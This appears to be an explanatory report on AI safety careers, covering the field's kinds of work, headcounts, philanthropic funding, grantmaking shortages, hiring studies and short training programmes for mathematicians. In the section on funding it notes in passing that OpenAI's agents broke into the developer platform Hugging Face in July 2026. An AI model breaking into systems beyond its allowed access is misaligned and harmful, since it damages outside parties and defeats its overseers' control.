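# The talent bottleneck in AI safety and the short training routes into the field for mathematicians

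## What AI safety work is, and why mathematicians are considering it

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes technical research on AI systems and policy work on how companies and governments build, use and regulate them. The harms range from a criminal hacking a hospital's computers with an AI model to people losing control of systems that outperform them. Researchers call the most extreme harms existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

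In 2017 only a few dozen people did this work full-time. The field has grown a great deal since, and many of its members say that a shortage of skilled people now limits it more than a shortage of money. New training programmes, lasting from a few weeks to half a year, aim to supply those people. Mathematicians are an obvious group to recruit because some of the research is mathematical, and because AI is disrupting their profession so badly that many are open to changing careers.

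### The kinds of work

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This is difficult because developers don't write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well, and a model can score well for reasons its developers never wanted. Some researchers work on scalable oversight, which means finding ways to check work that a person could not check alone. For example, a researcher might give reviewers long computer programs with planted errors, have an AI system point out suspicious lines, and measure whether the reviewers catch more errors with its help than without it.

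Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might record the activity inside a model while it processes true and false statements, look for a pattern that separates the two, and then alter the pattern to see whether the model's answers change. The last step matters because a pattern can accompany a behaviour without causing it. Newcomers can expect to find training programmes that offer interpretability projects. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which drew themes from the project lists of four programmes in December 2026, includes mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to reverse-engineer a network piece by piece.

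Testing means finding out what a model can do, and what it tends to do, before someone gets hurt. Practitioners call these tests evaluations. The nonprofit Apart Research builds them for harmful manipulation by AI models, according to its *About* page. Whoever writes such a test must decide what separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, invent situations where a model could gain by manipulating someone, and set a scoring rule that two graders would apply the same way.

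Security work protects the models and the machines they run on. A security engineer at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI) might restrict which employees and computers can reach a model's weights, since a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the lab's safeguards. Other engineers work on the chips. The Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG) project aims to build mechanisms into AI chips that would let an owner prove how the chips are being used without exposing private data. A government would need something like this to enforce a limit on large training runs.

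Policy staff work on the rules themselves and on plans that governments do not yet know they need. The Windfall Trust, for instance, studies how AI might change the economy and drafts policies to spread the gains widely. That example and FlexHEG both come from *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, a contractor's account of cataloguing the field for several weeks in the spring of 2026. The contractor was surprised that the field included chip designers.

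Field-building is work that recruits, trains, funds or connects people in AI safety. A field-builder might organise a weekend research sprint, in which teams of newcomers pick a safety problem on Friday and hand in a short project on Sunday. Apart Research has run more than 50 sprints with over 8,700 participants, while its longer fellowship has taken just over 100 researchers. *Field Building Projects*, a page from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, lists other examples, including workshops, competitions and online teaching materials. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues for this work on the grounds that one hour of it may make many hours of direct work possible. The guide supports this with success stories, but we can't tell from them how many of the same people would have entered the field anyway.

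Most newcomers think first of alignment research or governance (policy work). According to *A map of work needed to achieve safe AI*, an overview for beginners, both have become more competitive and the real shortages are probably elsewhere.

### How many people do it

The best current estimate, from 80,000 Hours, is that over a thousand people were working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2025, a rise of about 3,000 per cent in eight years. In an older estimate for the same organisation, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) arrived at about 400 full-time equivalents, counting two half-time workers as one person. Hilton included only direct work on existential risk, so the two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the field has clearly grown.

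A better count is on its way. MATS, which runs a research fellowship described below, paid for the cataloguing project of spring 2026. The project involved finding every organisation that works on AI safety, then establishing or estimating its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. MATS owns the data and planned a formal report for later that year.

Any such total will be imprecise, for reasons the contractor gives in the notes. One funder held senior roles at four organisations, so a careless count would include him four times. Contractors, including the one doing the counting, tend not to be listed anywhere. Some websites contain only a statement of concern and a contact address, left over from a short-lived effort. Other organisations work on AI safety only part of the time. Non-Trivial, which supports young researchers on problems from climate to global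 health, puts perhaps 10 to 25 per cent of its effort into AI risk, and it is unclear how many of its staff to count. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations, including funders, government bodies and training programmes as well as research groups, so even a complete list of names would mix people who do safety research with people who fund it.

Counts that cover only the AI companies are smaller. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, roughly estimates that the people at these companies who focus on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. That is compatible with a field of a thousand or more, since many of the others work at nonprofits, universities and government bodies. On any of these figures, the field is small enough that a programme training a hundred people a year can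 change its make-up.

### Courses, bootcamps, fellowships and residencies

Four kinds of programme lead into the field, and they ask for very different amounts of a person's life.

A course is a taught introduction to the subject, usually part-time and online, that doesn't involve producing a research result. People with a job or a teaching load can take one in the evenings to see whether the subject interests them. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, whose small team has introduced thousands of people to AI safety. A bootcamp is full-time and lasts several weeks. It teaches practical machine-learning skills, such as building and training a small neural network and then examining how it works inside, and it suits people who know they want to do technical work but have never done any. ARENA is the standard example.

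In a fellowship such as MATS, each participant does research with a mentor, an established researcher who sets or approves the project and meets the fellow regularly. Fellowships pay a stipend and usually last two to six months. Fellows should leave with work to show employers.

"Residency" is the loosest of the four labels. It generally means a paid stay inside an organisation, and some residencies are hard to tell from fellowships. The Anthropic Residency differs most clearly, because it is for established technical leaders, while fellowships take promising people and supervise them. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026), which added the residency to its listings in November, describes it as a paid research placement of six weeks to six months.

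Nobody has to go through these in order, and cleverhack notes that most of the programmes on its map require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Timing is a more common obstacle, because programmes recruit once or twice a year and have short application windows. By October 2026, applications had already closed for many of the groups starting that winter.

### Mathematicians in late 2026

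Research mathematicians make their careers by proving new theorems, and departments have hired and promoted on that basis for decades. AI systems now prove major open results, sometimes at the request of amateurs.

*Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a post by an academic mathematician on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, describes colleagues who fear for their jobs. Some are distressed at the thought that their life's work no longer matters. A year earlier, the same colleagues reacted to talk of AI risk with disbelief. Now they also ask what they should do, and the author admits to having no good answer. Frontier labs are offering jobs, and people who have led research groups for decades are going to OpenAI. The author complains that many of them haven't given five minutes' thought to existential risk. People disagree about whether joining a lab helps or harms safety.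 At least one mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, has gone to OpenAI specifically to work on safety. He is a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

These are the impressions of one person, who has a reason to stress the urgency because the post is an appeal to AI safety people to reach mathematicians quickly. The replies are more mixed. One commenter doubts that most mathematicians will lose their work and guesses that number theorists, analysts and combinatorialists may be the most exposed. Another says that the big breakthroughs so far have come from strong professionals who put important questions to the models, which would mean that expertise is still valuable. That is some comfort to people who already have the expertise, but less to a doctoral student, who still has to acquire it and cannot know how useful it will be by then.

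*We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, makes the hopeful case best. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, accepts the premise. Sahai reports working with AI systems that already produce beautiful new ideas, and expects that human researchers will soon be unable to keep up. Sahai concludes that society will need more people who can understand such ideas, because somebody has to decide what to do with them.

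Sahai imagines an AI system that designs a one-terawatt fusion plant on principles no human had thought of, with robots ready to build it. No similar plant has a track record that could give people confidence in the design. The AI system might supply a mathematical proof that the design is safe, and Sahai sees no need for people to redo that proof by hand. But a theorem holds only within a model of the world. Trusting the guarantee therefore requires people with the mathematical training to understand the model, the experiments that support it and where it may be wrong. Sahai proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve", groups of such people whom society can call on when an AI-made breakthrough has large consequences. Research groups might spend a term or a year on a single set of ideas.

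Sahai answers two objections. The first is that perhaps AI systems should also judge the power station. Sahai calls this a serious position but rejects it because enormous decisions would then rest on reasons that no human community understands. The second is that AI tools may make each mathematician so productive that a few will be enough. Sahai replies that human biology limits how fast people can reach deep understanding, and that no tool removes this limit.

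The second reply is weaker than the first. Even if one person can absorb only so much, the number of people the work requires depends on how many breakthroughs arrive and how many of them society insists on understanding before it acts. The essay also argues about what societies ought to pay for rather than forecasting employment, so a mathematician choosing a career in 2026 has to ask whether they will pay. Still, the job that Sahai describes already exists on a small scale. AI safety organisations pay people to work on scalable oversight, the problem of checking the work of a system that outperforms its checkers.

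On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians cope with AI's rapid rise in their field. A week later Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry for a two-day summit. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists the group's ten main recommendations, several of which would have been startling a few years ago.

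The participants want the profession to stop placing primary value on being first to prove a result, especially when an AI tool could easily produce the argument. They want departments to give credit for posing new questions, explaining known results well, maintaining shared software, and turning correct but unreadable AI proofs into mathematics that people can follow. They also want experts to guide the building of libraries of formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. Because the outlook is so uncertain, they suggest that departments might for now accept research statements (the documents in which job applicants describe their work) that don't mention future research plans.

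Hiring committees don't have to follow any of these recommendations, and the participants concede that many of the changes may temporarily add to existing staff's workload. But two of their proposals bear directly on AI safety. They call for lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, and name AI safety as one of the purposes, alongside discovery and human understanding. They also ask departments to make moving between academia and other sectors easier through flexible leave, joint appointments and internships. A professor with one term's leave could complete many of the fellowships now on offer and then return to their department.

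## The argument that people are scarcer than money

When people in AI safety say that talent is the bottleneck, they mean that one more suitable person would help the field more than one more donation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Funders have money for more good safety work than people are now doing.
2. Organisations that want to hire cannot find enough suitable people.
3. A suitable person's work is worth more than their salary plus the time that colleagues spend managing them.
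4. Training programmes can turn able outsiders into suitable people, and many of those outsiders would not have come otherwise.

The conclusion is that someone who could do this work should usually do it rather than take a better-paid job and donate, and that donors should pay for training as well as research. The premise about training is independent of the others, because a field can be badly short of people even if its courses don't supply any.

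### Short of people at one salary, short of money at another

An organisation is talent-constrained if one more suitable person would help it more than the money needed to employ them. It is funding-constrained if suitable people and projects are waiting for money.

Suppose a nonprofit has $600,000 a year to hire six researchers at $100,000 each, and estimates that each does $300,000 worth of work a year. Only four suitable people will work for that salary, so two positions stay unfilled and $200,000 goes unspent. Another donation would change nothing, but a fifth suitable person would do $300,000 worth of work for $100,000.

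The nonprofit then raises everyone's salary to $150,000. Ten suitable people now want the job, but the $600,000 budget pays for only four, the same number as before. An eleventh candidate would change nothing, while a gift of $300,000 would fill the two empty desks. The nonprofit is now short of money, although neither its budget nor the number of researchers in the world has changed. Anyone who says that a field lacks talent therefore has to specify the salary.

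Employers have reasons not to end the shortage by raising pay. If the nonprofit raised all salaries to $150,000 to attract one more person, its salary bill would rise from $400,000 to $750,000, so that person would in effect cost $350,000, more than their work is worth. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* gives a milder case, in which an employer with ten staff raises everyone's pay by 10 per cent to get an eleventh, who in effect costs about twice the old salary. Some candidates also care little about money, and higher pay doesn't shorten a slow search or a long training period.

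An organisation can also lack both people and money, or neither. One with plenty of applicants and money may still be unable to grow because nobody has time to manage new staff. It lacks capacity, meaning the ability to select, supervise and manage people. 80,000 Hours popularised the phrase "talent gap" but came to regret it, partly because it suggests that anyone clever can help. A field usually lacks people with a particular and rare combination of skills, which is also why talent-constrained organisations still reject most applicants.

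### The dollar value of a recent hire

The phrase goes back to *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (Todd, November 2015). Todd's organisation, 80,000 Hours, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. Many of its members had planned to "earn to give" by taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. But from 2014 large donors began to fund work on AI and other neglected problems, and 80,000 Hours thought these donors were creating jobs faster than people could learn to fill them.

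The world still spent only about $9 million on AI safety in 2017, according to a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate cited in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

That year, 80,000 Hours tried to put a dollar value on the shortage by surveying 38 people, most of them at a meeting of effective altruism leaders in Oakland, California. It asked how much money would have made up for one of their typical recent hires being unavailable to them or anyone else for another three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one (*What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?*, 2017). The average for a senior hire was $7.6 million, but removing one extreme answer cut it by more than half.

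The same people's answers to another question were much less dramatic and showed only a modest preference for people over money. On average, they thought that doubling their funding would let them do 36 per cent more good, and that doubling their pool of talent would let them do 48 per cent more.

80,000 Hours' *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018) received responses from 37 people, about two-thirds of those invited. The reworded question asked what payment would make up for a recent hire stopping work for three years. The median answer rose to $3 million for senior hires and $450,000 for junior ones. This is weak evidence of a worsening shortage, since the medians are based on only 27 and 26 answers and the average for senior hires fell. The answers also varied widely, with a tenth of respondents valuing a senior hire at $380,000 or less and a tenth at $20 million or more. Organisations also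 rated their constraints from 0 to 4, averaging 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding.

These surveys were not specifically about AI safety. A few respondents worked on AI, including one each at OpenAI and DeepMind, but others came from GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, and Animal Charity Evaluators. In the 2018 survey's one question about AI safety researchers, 18 people said how much Open Philanthropy, then the movement's largest funder, should pay for one more person who could get a technical safety job at a leading organisation. Their median answer was $2.5 million. When respondents to the same survey picked the skills that the movement as a whole would need, 19 chose machine learning and AI expertise, but only three chose mathematics, statistics and other quantitative work.

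The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the 2019 round, which had 33 respondents. Their ratings of the two constraints had barely changed. The other constraint they mentioned most often was a lack of people to manage and train newcomers.

By then 80,000 Hours was telling readers not to base career decisions on its dollar figures. Its *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) offers four explanations for the high figures. The simplest is that the respondents were wrong. Most seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and losing a colleague is easier to picture than everything a few million dollars could do. They also had a motive to make their own hiring look good.

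Another explanation is that good candidates differ widely in value once an employer subtracts the cost of managing them. In an illustration from the article, managing any new hire takes $100,000 worth of a manager's time each year. A candidate who produces $150,000 worth of work then adds $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The best candidate's work is worth 36 per cent more than the next candidate's, but the net value is five times as high. If real hiring is anything like this, an organisation can value its latest recruit highly and still see no point in hiring the next applicant.

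The remaining explanations weaken the argument more. Replacing someone takes a costly search, so the figures reflect the value of a colleague whom the organisation has already found and trained, not that of a newcomer. And an organisation that can raise money whenever it likes will name a huge sum because it has little use for another dollar. Its high figure then reflects how easily it raises funds, and a donor could give to a poorer organisation instead.

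### What the FTX collapse did to the claim

In early 2022 money looked even more plentiful. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's most famous donor, and his new Future Fund quickly became one of the largest funders of AI safety. That November FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned, and grantees who had planned around promised money learned that much of it would never come. Some who had already received grants worried that the bankruptcy estate would demand the money back.

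The people waiting to hire or start projects were still there, but within days they were short of money instead of people. The shortage could change this quickly because a handful of donors supplied most of the funds. The 2017 and 2018 surveys measured how leaders felt while those donors were rich and generous, and could not show how long this would last. The damage to the movement's reputation lasted longer than the shock to its budgets. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes a movement still dealing with Bankman-Fried's fall when a much larger fortune may soon become available.

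### The money in late 2026

Philanthropists gave AI safety roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give around $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the figures in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November.

| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Formerly Open Philanthropy; mostly the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
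| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, strongest in Europe and Asia | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly the money of investor Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
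| Lightcone Commons | New shared funding round with several donors | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast multi-donor fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | | about $17m | $53m |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and a few totals include work on other problems. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain, since by November it had not published a list of the safety-related grants it had described in June. But the table also leaves out what frontier labs and governments spend on their own safety staff.

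Even so, money has probably grown faster than the number of people in the field. The money rose more than sixtyfold in eight years, from $9 million to about $570 million, while the number of people grew about thirtyfold by the 80,000 Hours estimate, though the two comparisons don't count quite the same things. The money is on course to triple in 2026.

The money still comes from very few sources. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected total for 2026, and Moskovitz is also paying for nearly half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. Coefficient has tried to broaden its donor base. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that more than $200 million of what Coefficient directed in 2025 came from other donors. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger,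 2026).

Coefficient's recent grants are large for a field of this size. They include $160 million to an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years to the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. In September 2026 Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 for an early idea to $200 million or more for an organisation ready to expand. Coefficient would not need to advertise for founders if its main problem were a lack of money.

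### Forty billion dollars a year

Much more money may be coming. In a September 2026 interview by Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, put new giving to all American causes at about $40 billion a year. People sometimes mistake this figure for a forecast of giving to AI safety.

The figure depends on several assumptions. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, had estimated that if Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market, their founders, staff and investors would have about $370 billion to give away. Berger assumed that they would spend 10 per cent each year, or $37 billion. For comparison, Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA Foundation figures in Fortune (2026).

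The 10 per cent payout rate is the weakest assumption. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the donor consultancy Geneva Global, predicts that AI donors will behave like earlier rich people and pay out closer to the minimum. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 per cent of their assets a year, and at that rate the same fortune would yield about $18.5 billion a year. Nobody knows what share AI safety would get, but even a twentieth of that would be over $900 million a year, about half of what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

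Part of the condition came true in November 2026, when Anthropic went public. So far the listing has affected donors' holdings more than the amount anyone receives. Shareholders who intend to donate can now see a public price for their shares and will eventually be able to sell them on the market. However, newly listed companies usually bar staff from selling for some months, and the Anthropic founders' promises to give away most of their wealth are not legally binding. The few weeks since the listing are also too little time to set up a foundation and hire people to run it.

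Independent groups investigate AI companies when something goes wrong, as Redwood did after OpenAI's agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) also points out that if these groups come to depend on donations of AI shares, their budgets will rise and fall with the value of the companies they investigate. Grantees who lived through the collapse of FTX will recognise the danger of relying on one industry.

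### Few people to give the money away

A donor with $100 million and a full-time job needs someone else to find good projects. In AI safety, grantmakers do this work, and Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do it full-time. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient after two and a half years, made the estimate in 20 minutes and has low confidence in it. Including managers and advisers would bring the total to perhaps 70 to 90. Either way, each grantmaker is responsible for tens of millions of dollars a year.

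When grantmakers assess an application, they investigate the applicant, question the plan, and often reshape it by asking for a bigger budget or making the second half of the grant depend on results.
The work is slower when there is no application. The grantmaker notices that nobody is doing some important piece of work, writes a plan for an organisation that would do it, persuades someone to found it, and helps them begin. While at Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them.

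About six weeks later, Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, made the same complaint in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posting as lukeprog (2026). He writes that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hires one fewer, the money usually stays in the bank for another year. Coefficient had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied, and had closed an open call for proposals so that staff could look for founders. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports similar complaints from other large funders and concludes that the field needs dozens more grantmakers.

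The people making this claim have something to gain, since posts that call these jobs vital also advertise them. Marcus Abramovitch, who makes grants through Manifund, checked the claim in the comments. He assumed about 1,400 people in the field and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants, and many of the remaining grants are renewals. Abramovitch thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than this, and that some grantmakers might do more good by moving to research or policy.

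A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the people already in the field are the wrong ones to count, because much of the work consists of bringing in people who would join if somebody funded them. That is a fair answer, but it makes the shortage impossible to measure, since almost any number of people might join with funding. Hazell's rejected and delayed proposals are better evidence because those applicants already existed.

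Funders have been hiring quickly. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of published writing on the field's hiring, reports that Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year and that Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. It suggests that they could not grow much faster without getting worse at grantmaking.

### The groups that still lack money

Talk of unspent billions sounds absurd to applicants who have just been rejected. In July 2026 a new funding round called grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those got nothing. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding all 58 would have cost less than $2 million, a tiny fraction of Coefficient's budget.

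Small grants to individuals also became harder to get for a while. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual place for newcomers to apply, made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024. Its public database lists only 20 for 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The smaller Transformative AI Fund has replaced it.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Muehlhauser's post by naming five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including MATS and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Alexander had sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose part-time recommenders spend a month or two assessing applicants before directing millions of dollars to them. He asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same. If quick judgements are good enough, the money should already have reached these organisations; otherwise, the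 Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm.

In his reply, lukeprog gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient alone, and money from them is scarcer. It may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has had time to assess, or its needs may have grown since the last grant. Or it could use more money well, but Coefficient has better options for that money.

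The delays he describes support his case that grantmakers are scarce, but his other reasons support part of Alexander's case. An organisation that needs a second funder and can't find one is in practice short of money, and so is one whose good project falls just below Coefficient's standard. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that Coefficient will not fund some categories of project, whatever their quality. Because Coefficient holds more than half the field's philanthropic money, a project it refuses can be hard to fund elsewhere.

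Rejected applicants tend to see the claim that talent is scarce as bait. One anonymous commenter on the same post complained that organisations beg for applications, turn nearly everyone away, and blame a lack of funds when pressed. Some organisations may well be short of funds. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many research fellowships receive many applications and still accept fewer people than they have room for, and more money would not fill those places unless the organisers lowered their standards.

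Grantmaking that takes less staff time seems to relieve some of the pressure. Twelve part-time recommenders helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommend $63 million in its 2026 main round, more than twice the top of its forecast. BlueDot Impact, the course provider, had made 1,276 grants by November, almost all in 2026 and averaging about $7,000. It decides on its small rapid grants in five days on average. Its career transition grants, which pay people to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, take about 12 days and go up to $200,000. A mathematician who wants to spend a few months retraining therefore has a much better chance of getting funded than the fate of the Long-Term Future Fund would suggest.

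Coefficient wants its staff to spend their time on building large new organisations, though, and quick grants of a few thousand dollars won't do that. It hires grantmakers straight from university, and lukeprog says that several of them moved large sums within 18 months. Coefficient has more money than any other funder in the field, but it can hire only so many beginners before it needs more experienced people to manage them. Hiring managers at research organisations describe the same difficulty in interviews.

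## What hiring studies say is missing

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had 35 staff in the summer of 2026 and wanted many times that number. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money but not find the people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Low pay is probably not the main obstacle at that salary, although frontier labs want many of the same people. MATS, whose fellowship trains researchers for employers like METR, has run two rounds of interviews to find out what kinds of people these employers lack.

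### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders, policy experts and others. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, May 2024) reports the results and divides researchers into three types that people in the field still use.

Connectors come up with new research agendas. They use a theory of how AI systems might go wrong to decide which experiments matter, and most of them can run those experiments too. Iterators experiment quickly, using each result to choose the next test, usually within an existing agenda. Amplifiers can do some research themselves but are most useful as managers of people and projects, or as communicators.

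| Employer | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs wanted Iterators most, to work through a long backlog of experiments. A typical small organisation existed to pursue one Connector's idea, so it had little use for a second Connector, and it was usually short of money. Once it approached 20 staff, the founders could no longer manage everyone and began looking for Amplifiers. Academics also wanted Iterators most, though they valued Connectors more than the labs did.

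Hardly anyone wanted inexperienced Connectors, and the field was attracting too many of them. When asked whether the organisation could use another "big ideas" person, one interviewee replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because plenty of people already had bad ones. This should worry mathematicians, since a doctorate in pure mathematics rewards original theory and rarely involves experiments.

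The ranking is more than two and a half years old, and even at the time the interviewees disagreed about what they would need next. MATS also reported a blended consensus rather than counting answers, so we can't tell how many of the 31 people agreed with any given point.

### Capable applicants and empty posts

John Teichman of MATS updated the study in the last quarter of 2025 by interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included frontier labs, other companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Only a few of the interviews were about governance, and the published account is a summary of impressions with no statistics.

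Teichman found that many talented juniors were entering the field, but that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise them. This shortage can leave posts empty.

Suppose a research group has six juniors and two senior researchers, who can each properly supervise three. A donor pays for four more posts, and 400 people apply. Thirty of them would do good work after six months of close supervision. Another three could choose a sensible project and carry it out alone from the start. Hiring any of the thirty would take a senior researcher's time away from the current juniors, whose work would suffer. So the group rejects all thirty and makes offers to the three, but two of them go to frontier labs instead. Three of the four funded posts stay empty.

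The group has acted sensibly, but the field has lost thirty capable people. Few of them will be senior enough to supervise others in five years, so the shortage continues. Individual employers also have little reason to end the shortage, since a junior researcher who has just become useful can leave for a better-paid job.

The same shortage makes employers cautious about hiring, because a bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare. They prefer someone they have already worked with, or someone recommended by a researcher whose judgement they know. They give little weight to ordinary academic references; one interviewee said that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships have become important partly because they let a known researcher watch a candidate for months. Even so, some employers thought three months was too short to tell independent researchers from people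 who do well only under close supervision.

A shortage of supervision limited hiring, but some large organisations had senior people with time to spare and still could not get internal approval for more posts.

MATS has an interest in telling employers that fellowships are essential. But its finding that supervision is scarce also suggests that the field already has plenty of promising juniors, who are mostly what fellowships produce. Because that is awkward for MATS, the finding is more believable than a call for more fellowships would be.

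AI tools were making things harder for juniors. Interviewees said experienced engineers got more out of AI coding agents because they noticed and corrected badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the code, and somebody had to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over routine experiments. Employers had ranked Connectors near the bottom in 2024, and the organisations were still mostly looking for Iterators when Teichman spoke to them. In the discussion below the report, MATS said it had not formally checked how well the 2024 study had held up, but its impression was that labs now wanted Iterators with exceptional research taste, meaning judgement about which questions are worth pursuing.

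### More fellows than advertised research jobs

The overview *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers more kinds of work. In late April 2026, its author, Weronika Żurek, collected about three years of posts and documents on hiring. Żurek also drew on conversations with people in the field and five unpublished interviews with senior operations staff. Żurek had been in AI safety for only four months when the overview came out, and warns that a few organisations, especially MATS, wrote most of the material. The overview's conclusion that senior researchers are scarce therefore relies heavily on Teichman's interviews and does not independently confirm them, although research by BlueDot also suggested that senior researchers are scarce.

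According to the overview, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, based on Żurek's own count, which was then unpublished. Even so, Żurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 juniors to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many people as 80,000 Hours counted in the whole field in 2025.

These figures are compatible because acceptance rates count applications, and one person can send many. If everyone applied to ten programmes that each accepted 3 per cent, up to three people in ten could still get a place. Some programmes are also less selective. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4 per cent in summer 2025. For summer 2026 it made 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, or 5.7 per cent, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

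Nobody has a full count of the jobs open to these fellows. The closest is Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), which analyzes the AI safety and security posts that 80,000 Hours advertised on its job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The posts average about 1,200 a year, and the board listed research as a main skill for 1,571 of them, or about 520 a year. At that rate, four or five people would finish a fellowship in 2026 for every research post advertised.

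The real ratio could be quite different. The board has been growing, so a three-year average probably understates the jobs available in 2026, and organisations fill many posts without advertising them. Some fellows go back to a doctorate or start an organisation. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers more than 600 alumni and current fellows of nine programmes, found that over 10 per cent did another fellowship, so a count of fellows includes some people more than once. But fellows also compete with experienced applicants who never did a fellowship. Even if there were twice as many research jobs as the board suggests, there would be fewer jobs than fellows.

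80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found that most advertised jobs were for people with one to nine years' experience, with fewer for complete beginners or very senior people. However, employers often told 80,000 Hours that they would love to hire people with decades of experience but might not advertise for them.

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) suggests a much worse market for beginners. On 17 June 2026, eight AI safety organisations had 69 open posts on their own hiring systems. About four of these (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles such as director. This fits Teichman's account. But the two analyses together don't prove that hiring standards rose between 2025 and 2026, because 69 posts on one day is a small sample and the analyses define a junior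 post differently.

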